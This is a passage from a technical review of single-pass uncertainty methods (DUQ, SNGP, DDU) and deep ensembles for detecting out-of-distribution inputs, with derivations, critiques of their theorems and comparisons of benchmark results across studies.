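Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues get the opposite result by using the data to choose the prior, an established approach called empirical Bayes. They pick the prior that makes the training data most probable. If any prior is allowed, this prior puts all its probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood. The likelihood is the same at all of these settings, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members have all reached the maximum is such a distribution, so averaging their predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

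The proof is correct, but the theorem cannot explain why five networks are better than one. A single network that reaches the maximum meets the same conditions, with a prior that puts all its probability on that network's weights. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors qualify, that the theorem does not identify which would give the best uncertainty, and that such priors arguably make Bayesian inference trivial. Real training also stops short of the exact maximum.

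*A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (Milios, Michiardi and Filippone, 2020) modifies the ensemble by training each member on a randomly perturbed version of the data and the prior. Under certain geometric conditions, each member's training steps bring the ensemble closer to the posterior. Plain deep ensembles have no such guarantee. Their behavior on CIFAR-10 seems approximately Bayesian, but their design doesn't seem to ensure this elsewhere.

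It is also unclear how much a detector would gain from a better approximation. Izmailov and colleagues compared their HMC networks with a deep ensemble and a single ordinary network. HMC was the most accurate of the three on clean images. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, its accuracy was 71%, the same as the single network's, while the deep ensemble reached 77%.

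## How do DUQ and SNGP measure distance from the training data in one pass?

Deep ensembles, MC dropout and SWAG average the predictions of several versions of an ordinary network. If all the versions are confident about a house number, the average is too. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) and SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) change the network itself so that one pass gives both a class and an estimate of the input's distance from the training data.

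The case for doing this starts from the output layer. As Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, point out, an ordinary classifier computes each logit as an inner product:

$$z_k = h(x)^\top \beta_k$$

Here h(x) is the last hidden layer's feature vector, and $\beta_k$ holds the learned weights for class k. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, which is proportional to the distance of h(x) from the decision boundary, the flat surface where the two classes tie. If the gap grows by 2 for every unit of distance, confidence is 0.88 one unit from the boundary and 0.99995 five units away. The training data affect this calculation only through what the network learned, so a point five units from the boundary gets the same confidence whether it has a thousand training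 examples around it or none.

### The two-moons plots

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares DUQ with a deep ensemble on "two moons", a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. Both were trained on 1,000 points, and their uncertainty was then mapped across the plane. The ensemble was uncertain only in a diagonal strip between the crescents, so it was certain even in corners of the plane with no data. DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain away from them, including in the gap between them.

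Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 12-layer networks and added a third cluster of points that they left out of training. A deep ensemble of ten networks and MC dropout with ten samples were again uncertain near the boundary, but they assigned low uncertainty to the unseen cluster. SNGP assigned that cluster high uncertainty, as did a Gaussian process applied directly to the two coordinates, which is the usual reference method for problems this small.

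The 2020 SNGP plots showed the variance of the logits for SNGP but a measure based on the predicted probability for the ensemble and dropout, so they did not compare the methods on equal terms. When Liu and colleagues used the probability-based measure for every method, the decision boundary showed up more strongly in SNGP's plot too. The extended version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), used one measure throughout, and SNGP still looked much like the reference Gaussian process. The diagnosis therefore seems to hold when all methods are compared on the same measure.

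Measuring disagreement between the ensemble's members instead would not have helped, because mutual information, which measures that disagreement, is also low wherever the averaged prediction is confident. But two moons is such a simple task that the members all generalise in nearly the same way, and they might not on photographs.

### Distance awareness and feature collapse

Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some measure u of its uncertainty depends on x only through its distance from the training data:

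$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{D})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\|x - x'\|^2$$

where v is a monotonic function, which should increase if a larger u means more uncertainty. The idea is sensible, but averaging over all the training data is an odd way to express it. Suppose half the training points lie at −5 on a line and half at 5. An input at 0, where there are no data, has an average squared distance of 25, and an input at 5, right on top of a cluster, has 50. By this definition the empty middle is more familiar than the training data. The 2022 version drops the square, which only makes the two inputs tie. SNGP does not actually compute this average. It uses a kernel that responds mainly to nearby training points, so the flaw is in the definition more than in the method.

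DUQ and SNGP measure distance between the features that the network computes rather than between pixel values. Pixel distance is a poor choice for photographs because shifting a picture slightly to the left changes most of its pixels but not its content.

But training does not reward features that separate unfamiliar classes from familiar ones, as Li and colleagues' test with dogs showed. A network trained only on cats and trucks may map an airplane to the same features as a truck, a problem van Amersfoort and colleagues called feature collapse. When this happens, no measure of distance between features can show that the airplane is unfamiliar.

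A distance-based method therefore needs a feature extractor that keeps different inputs apart and an output layer that responds to distance between features. DUQ uses a gradient penalty for the feature extractor and class centroids for the output layer. SNGP uses spectral normalisation for the feature extractor and a Gaussian process for the output layer.

### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one reference point per class, the centroid $e_c$. For each class it multiplies the features f(x) by a learned matrix $W_c$ and compares the result with the centroid through a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as distance grows:

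$$K_c(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\,\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The numerator is a mean squared distance because it averages over the centroid's n entries (512 for CIFAR-10). The length scale σ sets how quickly the kernel falls as that distance grows, and van Amersfoort and colleagues used 0.1 on images. At that setting, a mean squared distance of 0.01 gives a kernel value of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The value drops to exp(−2), or about 0.14, at 0.04 and to about four in a million at 0.25.

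The predicted class is the one with the largest kernel value, and that value is also the certainty score. The kernel values do not have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to zero, indicating that no class fits. The closest a softmax layer can come to this is equal probabilities for all classes, which could also result from a familiar but ambiguous image.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

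$$L = -\sum_c \Big[\,y_c \log K_c + (1 - y_c)\log(1 - K_c)\Big]$$

Suppose an image has kernel values of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01 for three classes. The loss is 0.66 if the first class is correct and 2.92 if the second is. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the features towards the correct centroid and away from the others.

Researchers used RBF networks for image recognition in the 1990s, long before DUQ, but soon abandoned them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients tended to vanish. An RBF kernel is nearly flat far from its centre, so an image mapped far from its class centroid produces almost no gradient. The logarithm in the loss fixes this for the correct class, because −log $K_c$ is the mean squared distance divided by 2σ², and its slope grows with distance.

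For stability, DUQ does not train the centroids by gradient descent. Each centroid is a moving average of the features of its class. If a batch contains $b_c$ images of class c, the updates are

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\,b_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{b_c} W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

With γ at 0.999, a batch's influence halves only after about 690 more batches. The centroids would still drift further apart with every batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues also penalise large weights.

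This design depends on each class forming one compact cluster of features. If a class formed two clusters, its centroid would fall between them, and DUQ would assign its highest certainty to inputs unlike its training data. The loss discourages this by pulling the features of every image in a class towards the same point, but this also encourages feature collapse.

### DUQ's gradient penalty

To counter collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

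$$\lambda\left[\,\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Big\|_2^2 - 1\right]^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows how much the sum of the kernel values changes with each pixel, so its length measures sensitivity to the input. The penalty is two-sided, so it applies when sensitivity is too low as well as when it is too high. For example, if the squared length of the gradient is 0.2, the two-sided penalty is 0.64λ, while a one-sided penalty that acts only above 1 would be zero.

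That difference matters because a constant function is perfectly smooth and so incurs no one-sided penalty. On the two moons dataset, DUQ with a one-sided penalty did no better than DUQ with no penalty. In both cases, patches of high certainty extended beyond the crescents into areas without data.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the two-sided penalty works speculative. The gradient points in a single direction in input space, and the penalty has no effect on sensitivity at right angles to it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the network could still collapse along 3,071 independent directions. They note that collapse seems mathematically possible even with the penalty, and they justify using it with empirical results.

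The penalty also conflicts with the main loss. The kernel is flat at its peak, so an image whose features exactly match the correct centroid has a gradient near zero and incurs the penalty. This may partly explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% without the penalty to 93.2% with it.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalising the gradients of the features directly, or of each kernel value separately, which looked better in theory. Both worked on two moons but gave inconsistent results on images, partly because these gradients take a lot of compute and had to be estimated with noisy random projections. They also tried a reversible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its features, so it cannot map different inputs to the same features. It did very well on two moons, but they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from it on images. They concluded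 that discarding information is an important part of why these models work. If so, the network has to discard the right information, which is much harder to express as a penalty.

An example in the same paper shows why training data can't determine which information matters. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let the label be the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional noise. The best classifier uses only $x_1$. Suppose it then receives the input (1, 1000), whose second value is about a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data. A doctor would want to know about this if $x_2$ were a medical measurement, but the classifier would be right to ignore it if $x_2$ were the temperature on a distant planet. The training data are identical in both cases, so deciding whether $x_2$ matters requires information from outside them. DUQ's penalty in effect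 assumes that changes in the input generally matter, and λ sets the strength of that assumption.

Choosing λ is awkward for the same reason. Tuning it on validation accuracy gives too small a value, and tuning it on the OOD data used in the final test would be cheating. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the λ whose certainty score best separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images, which needs no OOD data. They also had to choose a length scale for the two-moons plot. It did not affect accuracy, but the plot looked good only with values between 0.05 and 0.5, and they used 0.3.

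### SNGP: the argument for uniform predictions

SNGP comes with a more formal motivation. Liu and colleagues describe uncertainty estimation as a game between a model and nature. The model chooses a predictive distribution p for every possible input. Nature then chooses the true distribution p\*, which has to agree with the training data inside the training domain but can be anything outside it. The model tries to minimise its worst-case expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule S:

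$$\inf_p \; \sup_{p^*} \; S(p, p^*)$$

The expected score splits into a part inside the domain, which the training data have already determined, and a part outside it. Outside, nature can pick the worst label separately for every input. With two classes and the logarithmic score, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) costs 0.105 if the first class is correct and 2.303 if the second is, so an adversarial nature picks the second. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5) costs 0.693 either way. No other prediction has a lower worst case, and the same holds for more classes and for a wide family of scoring rules. The best strategy overall is therefore a mixture:

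$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{in domain}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{out of domain})$$

where K is now the number of classes. If a two-class network gives class A a probability of 0.9, but the input has only a 30% chance of belonging to the training domain, the mixture gives class A 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.62.

Liu and colleagues conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates, but their proof doesn't go that far. It shows that a good prediction must use the probability that an input is in the domain. It takes this probability as given, although the probability alone would already be an excellent OOD detector. The conclusion also depends on a separate, plausible assumption that distance from the training data is a good substitute for this probability.

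Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic. In the extended version, Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier that receives a pickup truck, a class found only in CIFAR-100. Leaning towards "truck" would be sensible there, but the uniform prediction gives "truck" no more probability than any other class.

### SNGP's output layer

SNGP replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel states how closely the function's values at two points should agree before any data arrive. SNGP uses an RBF kernel on the features h:

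$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - h'\|_2^2\right)$$

The kernel value is 0.61 for inputs whose features are 1 apart and 0.01 for inputs whose features are 3 apart. Observing one point therefore gives much information about nearby points and almost none about distant ones. After training, the variance at a new input is 1 − **k**ᵀV**k**, where **k** lists the kernel values between that input and every training example and V is a matrix that depends only on the training data. Far from all the training examples, every entry of **k** is close to zero, so the variance returns to 1.

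The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so its matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP avoids this with two approximations.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a layer of D cosines:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(W h + b)$$

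The entries of W are drawn from a standard Gaussian and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The inner product of Φ(h) and Φ(h′) averages D terms of the form 2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b). Averaging such a term over b leaves cos(w·(h − h′)), and averaging that over Gaussian w gives exactly the RBF kernel. With D at 1,024, the inner product is close to the kernel but not exact. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the approximation followed the exact Gaussian process, with some periodic ripples caused by the cosines.

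With these features, the Gaussian process becomes a linear model with one weight vector $\beta_k$ per class. The Laplace approximation then describes the uncertainty in those weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained values, with covariance $\Sigma_k$:

$$\Sigma_k = \Big(I + \sum_i a_{ik}\,\Phi(h_i)\,\Phi(h_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad a_{ik} = p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})$$

Here $a_{ik}$ is the weight of training example i for class k, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the trained model gives that class. Each example reduces the variance in the direction of its own features $\Phi(h_i)$. Directions that no training example points in keep their original variance, which lets the layer detect unfamiliar inputs. Computing the sum takes only one pass through the training data, in the final epoch.

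Because of the weight $a_{ik}$, the variance is not purely a measure of distance from the training data. A training example with a predicted probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with a probability of 0.99 gets about 0.01, so examples near the decision boundary reduce the variance most.

At test time SNGP takes these steps:

1. Compute the features h(x) with one pass through the network, and from them Φ(x).
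2. Compute the logits $\Phi^\top \beta_k$.
3. Compute the variances $\Phi^\top \Sigma_k \Phi$.
4. Combine the two into class probabilities.

For the last step, the 2020 paper draws ten sets of logits from the resulting Gaussian and averages their softmax outputs. The sampling involves only the output layer, so the network still runs once. The 2022 paper mostly uses a formula instead:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logits}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\mathrm{var}(x)}}\right)$$

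A larger variance shrinks the logits and moves the prediction towards uniform. In a two-class model, a logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982. A variance of 1, the maximum for the kernel above, lowers this only to 0.967, while a variance of 20 lowers it to 0.79 and a variance of 100 to 0.65. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the kernel by an adjustable amplitude, tuned on validation data from the training distribution. The best value ranged from 0.001 for DNA sequences to 20 for CIFAR-10. They found that the amplitude affects calibration but has little effect on OOD detection, since rescaling all variances hardly changes which inputs rank as most uncertain.

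The variance is also only half of the mechanism. A Gaussian process predicts logits near zero far from its data, and logits of zero already give uniform probabilities. In the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues exploited this by scoring OOD inputs with

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

which depends on the size of the logits $z_k$. Softmax discards that size: logits of (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), but u is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.007 for the second.

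### Spectral normalisation and its guarantee

The output layer can register only distances that survive the journey through the network. Liu and colleagues want the features to satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition, which bounds distances between features on both sides:

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|$$

If $L_1$ is 0.5 and $L_2$ is 2, inputs 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes to the input from moving the features far, which should help against adversarial examples.

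Most modern image classifiers consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input and pass on x + g(x). Liu and colleagues argue that DUQ's penalty suits such networks badly, since forcing the gradient of x + g(x) to have length 1 can push g towards zero and leave a block that does nothing. They limit g instead. Suppose g can change by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

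$$\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| + \|g(x) - g(x')\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| + \alpha\,\|x - x'\|$$

so a single block preserves at least a fraction 1 − α of any distance. By a similar argument it stretches distances by at most 1 + α. A network with L − 1 such blocks therefore has

$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{L-1}, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{L-1}$$

SNGP enforces the limit by controlling the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, it estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds a bound c, scales the matrix down so that the estimated norm equals c.

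The theorem is correct for α below 1, but the guarantee weakens very quickly with depth. For ten residual blocks the bounds are:

| α | Guaranteed minimum, as a share of the input distance | Maximum, as a multiple of the input distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

With α = 0.9, the theorem permits a network to shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. With α = 1, it guarantees nothing, although both papers include that case in the statement of the theorem. The proof in the 2020 paper assumes that α is below 1. This assumption is necessary because the correction g(x) = −x has α = 1, and a block that uses it maps every input to zero. These are worst cases, and a real network may preserve distances far better than the bound requires. But the bound is useful only when α is small, which tightly limits what each block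 can compute.

In practice Liu and colleagues did not use bounds that meet the condition.

| Task | Network | Bound c on the spectral norm | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 6 | No, c is above 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6 | No, c is above 1 |
| Classifying bacterial DNA | Small convolutional network | 10 | No, c is above 1 and there are no residual blocks |
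| Sorting requests to a chatbot | BERT, a pretrained language model | 0.95, on one layer near the output | No, the residual blocks have no bound |

Tight bounds on convolutional layers hurt accuracy, so the SNGP paper recommends the smallest bound c that keeps the original network's accuracy. It also suggests that the method may control a convolution's true spectral norm only roughly, and that other components such as batch normalisation may rescale it. The actual factor might therefore be well below 6, but the method does not ensure that it is below 1. For BERT, the paper reports that pretraining already preserved distances between sentences well enough.

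The theorem also requires as many features as inputs, so a small α would not be enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the 2020 version of SNGP compresses them to 128 before the Gaussian process, so it must lose some differences between images. The 2022 paper calls strict preservation of distance impossible and probably undesirable.

The theorem is also about distance between pixel values rather than the distance in meaning that motivates the method. Liu and colleagues answer that the bounds still hold for distance in meaning if the constants can vary from place to place. That is true, but if they vary freely, a larger distance between features no longer has to correspond to a larger difference in meaning.

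The experimental evidence for spectral normalisation is mixed. On the two moons dataset, a Gaussian process layer without it produced uncertainty that followed the decision boundary rather than distance from the training data. On CIFAR-10, however, the 2022 paper reports almost the same OOD detection scores with and without it. The output layer may account for most of the detection performance there, or residual connections, which pass the input along unchanged, may already prevent much of the feature collapse.

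### DUE and DDU

Later methods kept the regularised network and changed what comes after it. In 2021, van Amersfoort and co-workers proposed DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), which replaces SNGP's random features with a variational Gaussian process. This process summarises the training data with a small set of learned reference points called inducing points. In the one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the predictions of a variational Gaussian process did not return to zero away from the data and depended on where the inducing points lay. They add that more modern variational methods may fix this, and that the test was not meant to rank the two approaches.

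DDU, the method that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* introduces, drops the special output layer altogether. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, one pass over the training set collects the features z of every image and computes their mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $S_y$ for each class y. Each class then has a Gaussian, and the density of a new input is their weighted sum:

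$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_y, S_y)$$

where q(y) is the share of training images in class y. A low density means an unfamiliar input. Unlike DUQ's kernel, each Gaussian takes its width in every direction directly from the training features. If the features of a class have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving 0.5 away from the mean lowers the log density by 0.125 in the wide direction and by 12.5 in the narrow one.

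DDU uses the density only to measure how familiar an input is, and classifies with the softmax layer. The paper proves that the Gaussians that best describe the features need not give the best class probabilities, and vice versa. DDU can therefore treat low density as epistemic uncertainty and, for familiar inputs, softmax entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

This separation underlies the paper's objection that neither DUQ nor SNGP can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. In DUQ, the features of an ambiguous digit fall between two centroids. If the length scale is 0.1 and the mean squared distance to each centroid is 0.04, the certainty score is 0.14. An unfamiliar image at the same distance from its nearest centroid gets the same score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had suggested that DUQ can express ambiguity by placing the centroids of overlapping classes close together, but they too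 say that they have no formal way to tell the two kinds apart.

For SNGP, the objection is that the final probabilities already combine the logits with the variance. In principle, sets of sampled logits could be treated as ensemble members to compute mutual information, but that would require knowing how the uncertainties of different classes vary together, which SNGP does not model. SNGP does compute the variance separately before combining it with the logits, and in the 2020 plots the variance followed the decision boundary less closely than the final probabilities did. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the scores people usually take from SNGP than to the variance itself.

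The paper tested the objection with active learning, in which a model repeatedly requests labels for the images it is most uncertain about. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one, so a model that scored ambiguous digits as unfamiliar would waste most of its requests on them. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while a model that used softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. DUQ and SNGP did clearly worse than both DDU and a small ensemble that used mutual information.

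DDU still depends on features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. After training on a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, a residual network with spectral normalisation gave pictures of clothing much lower densities than digits. Two older architectures without residual connections or spectral normalisation gave the two kinds of image overlapping densities. The networks differ in architecture as well as in spectral normalisation, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The paper notes that residual connections alone make a network more sensitive to changes in its input.

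## Which methods best detect natural out-of-distribution inputs?

No method is best on every test. Ensembles of five or ten networks usually rank first or close to it when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. SNGP and DDU, which need only one network, often match or beat ensembles when the unfamiliar images look very different from the training images. DUQ's results are less consistent. These rankings depend on which score researchers compute from the networks, and the same method can do well in one laboratory and badly in another.

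### The first results for DUQ and SNGP

Van Amersfoort and colleagues evaluated DUQ on two pairs of datasets. In the first, networks trained on FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) were tested on detecting MNIST digits. Every network had the same three convolutional layers. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for one ordinary network and 0.861 for an ensemble of five, so ensembling closed only a small part of the gap. The gradient penalty contributed little here, since DUQ scored 0.948 without it.

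In the second, an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had to flag the house numbers of SVHN, and the ensemble did much better.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the gradient penalty | 0.861 |
| DUQ | 0.927 |
| Three networks | 0.926 |
| Five networks | 0.933 |
| Ten networks | 0.941 |
| Fifteen networks | 0.942 |

DUQ's score had a standard deviation of 0.013 across training runs, so it was level with ensembles of three to five networks. Without the penalty, DUQ scored lower than a single ordinary network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that photographs are varied enough for ensemble members to differ while still fitting the data, whereas simple pictures of clothing may not be.

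In the 2020 SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues used a larger network, the Wide ResNet-28-10, with ten members in the ensemble and ten samples for MC dropout. They reported AUPR:

| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| MC dropout | 0.971 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.757 |
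| Ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

SNGP is first in every column, and one network beating ten is an impressive result. But there are two reasons for doubt.

The ensemble and MC dropout may have lost partly because of the score used to compare the methods. Every method in the table used the Dempster–Shafer metric, which SNGP computes from the size of its logits. Liu and colleagues chose it because it works better for distance-aware models. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the softmax loss unchanged, so ordinary training hardly controls their size and does not tie it to distance from the data.

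The ordinary network's AUPR on SVHN was 0.781, barely better than the 0.72 or so that random guessing would give if house numbers are the positive class, because the SVHN test set has about 26,000 images and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. Adding spectral normalisation alone raised the AUPR to 0.974, which seems too large an effect to take at face value.

### The same methods with a different score

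In the 2022 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture and number of ensemble members, but this time they scored every method by its largest softmax probability and reported AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
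| MC dropout | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Ten ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ten SNGP networks | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

SNGP still beats the ensemble on SVHN, but the ensemble now wins both near-OOD tests. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, SNGP is hardly better than an ordinary network. Spectral normalisation alone makes almost no difference on SVHN (0.945 against 0.946), which supports the suspicion about the earlier figure. Because the two papers use different metrics, their rankings of the methods are comparable but their numbers are not directly comparable.

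The new score is biased against SNGP because softmax discards the size of the logits, which contains much of SNGP's information about distance. With the Dempster–Shafer metric, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.960 in the table. A comparison that uses one score for every method partly measures how well that score suits each method, so it seems reasonable to let each method use the score that suits it, as long as nobody chooses that score using the OOD test data.

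The rankings are unstable. For example, MC dropout was far better than an ordinary network on SVHN in 2020 but slightly worse in 2022. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly worse in 2020 but better in 2022.

The 2022 version tests only one part of DUQ, its gradient penalty. Liu and colleagues found DUQ's kernel layer hard to train with many classes, so they replaced it with SNGP's output layer. The resulting "DUQ-GP" scored 0.939 on SVHN and 0.900 on CIFAR-100, close to an ordinary network on both.

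The same paper also tested AugMix, a form of data augmentation that trains the network on mixtures of altered versions of each image. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained with AugMix scored 0.958 on SVHN and 0.923 on CIFAR-100, better than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks trained without it. AugMix helped much less when the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, and the ensemble still did better on the near-OOD test (0.814 against 0.798). Data augmentation can therefore matter as much as the choice of uncertainty method, and a comparison of methods means little if they were trained with different augmentation.

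### One pair of datasets, four laboratories

Two further studies ran several of the methods side by side. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* compared DDU, DUQ, SNGP and five-network ensembles on Wide ResNet-28-10, averaging over 25 runs. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a wider range of single-pass methods on a 50-layer residual network, with five runs each. All four groups tested CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so readers can see how well the results reproduce.

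| Study | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Ensemble | DUQ | SNGP | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | 0.906 | – | 0.933 | 0.927 | – | – |
| *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* | 0.944 | – | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.979 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 0.946 | 0.934 | 0.947 | – | 0.960 | – |
| Postels and colleagues | – | 0.885 | 0.937 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.663 |

Figures in the same column differ by more than most figures in the same row. An ensemble of five Wide ResNets reached 0.977 in one study, and an ensemble of ten reached 0.947 in another. The first study used entropy as its uncertainty score and the second used the largest probability, but the training also differed, so the choice of score may not fully explain the difference.

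DDU is the extreme case. It tied with the ensemble for first place in the paper that introduced it but came last, by a wide margin, in the study by Postels and colleagues. The architecture is unlikely to be the only reason, because the DDU paper reports that DDU also beats the other single-pass methods on a 50-layer residual network. But DDU uses a residual network slightly modified to be more sensitive to its input. Postels and colleagues also chose each method's regularisation strength by validation loss, which may not favour OOD detection. DDU evidently depends on details of the feature extractor that a user could easily get wrong.

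The near-OOD results disagree too. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports 0.921 for the ensemble, 0.913 for DDU, 0.911 for SNGP and 0.859 for DUQ, which is well below the 0.894 of an ordinary network. The ensemble also led in the 2022 SNGP paper. But Postels and colleagues found 0.758 for the ensemble, behind MC dropout at 0.820 and SNGP at 0.861. On STL-10, their ensemble scored 0.875, far ahead of SNGP at 0.726 and MC dropout at 0.686. STL-10 is an odd choice of OOD data because nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, so a detector that flags an STL-10 dog is reacting to the picture's style rather than to an unknown class.

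Mistakes in the set-up can also make detection look much easier than it is. For example, if the averages for batch normalisation come from a batch of only house numbers, the whole batch becomes easy to spot. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore used averages from the training data and prepared the OOD images in the same way as the ordinary ones. They point out that a deployed system would rarely receive a whole batch of unrelated OOD inputs at once.

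None of these four studies tested SWAG. Penrod and colleagues tested it, but on half-moons and handwritten digits. The closest evidence on photographs comes from Fort and colleagues, who measured disagreement about house numbers. Their measurement suggests that SWAG would be a weaker detector than an ensemble, but it does not give an AUROC.

### Entropy or mutual information

An ensemble's predictions must also be combined into a score. In theory, mutual information should work better than predictive entropy because it leaves out the ambiguity that ordinary images can also have. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* compared the two scores on the same five networks trained on CIFAR-10. Predictive entropy scored slightly higher on SVHN (0.977 against 0.972) and CIFAR-100 (0.921 against 0.913), while mutual information scored slightly higher on Tiny ImageNet (0.909 against 0.901).

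The paper attributes this to the small number of ambiguous images in standard datasets. If aleatoric uncertainty is low for nearly every ordinary input, high entropy almost always indicates an unfamiliar input, and subtracting the aleatoric part doesn't improve detection. Real data are often more ambiguous. A hospital's ordinary scans may include many on which doctors disagree, and an entropy score would flag those along with the unfamiliar ones. Results on CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how well entropy works on such data.

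The same paper proves a related result about single networks. If an ensemble gives two inputs the same predictive entropy but the first has higher mutual information, the members' average entropy must be lower for the first input. At least one member must therefore be more certain about the first input than about the second.

For example, two members might predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for an unfamiliar input, and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for a merely ambiguous one. A detector that used either network alone would rank the ambiguous input as more unfamiliar. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are, but it shows how one ordinary network can be confident about an input that an ensemble correctly flags as unfamiliar.

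### Text and DNA

In the CLINC test, a chatbot has to recognise requests that it cannot serve. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on 150 kinds of request, with 150 example sentences for each, and then mixed in 1,500 sentences that fitted none of them. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.897, MC dropout 0.938, an ensemble of ten networks 0.964 and SNGP 0.969. The reported spread is about 0.01, so SNGP and the ensemble performed about equally. On AUPR, SNGP scored 0.880, the ensemble 0.862, DUQ 0.806 and MC dropout 0.799.

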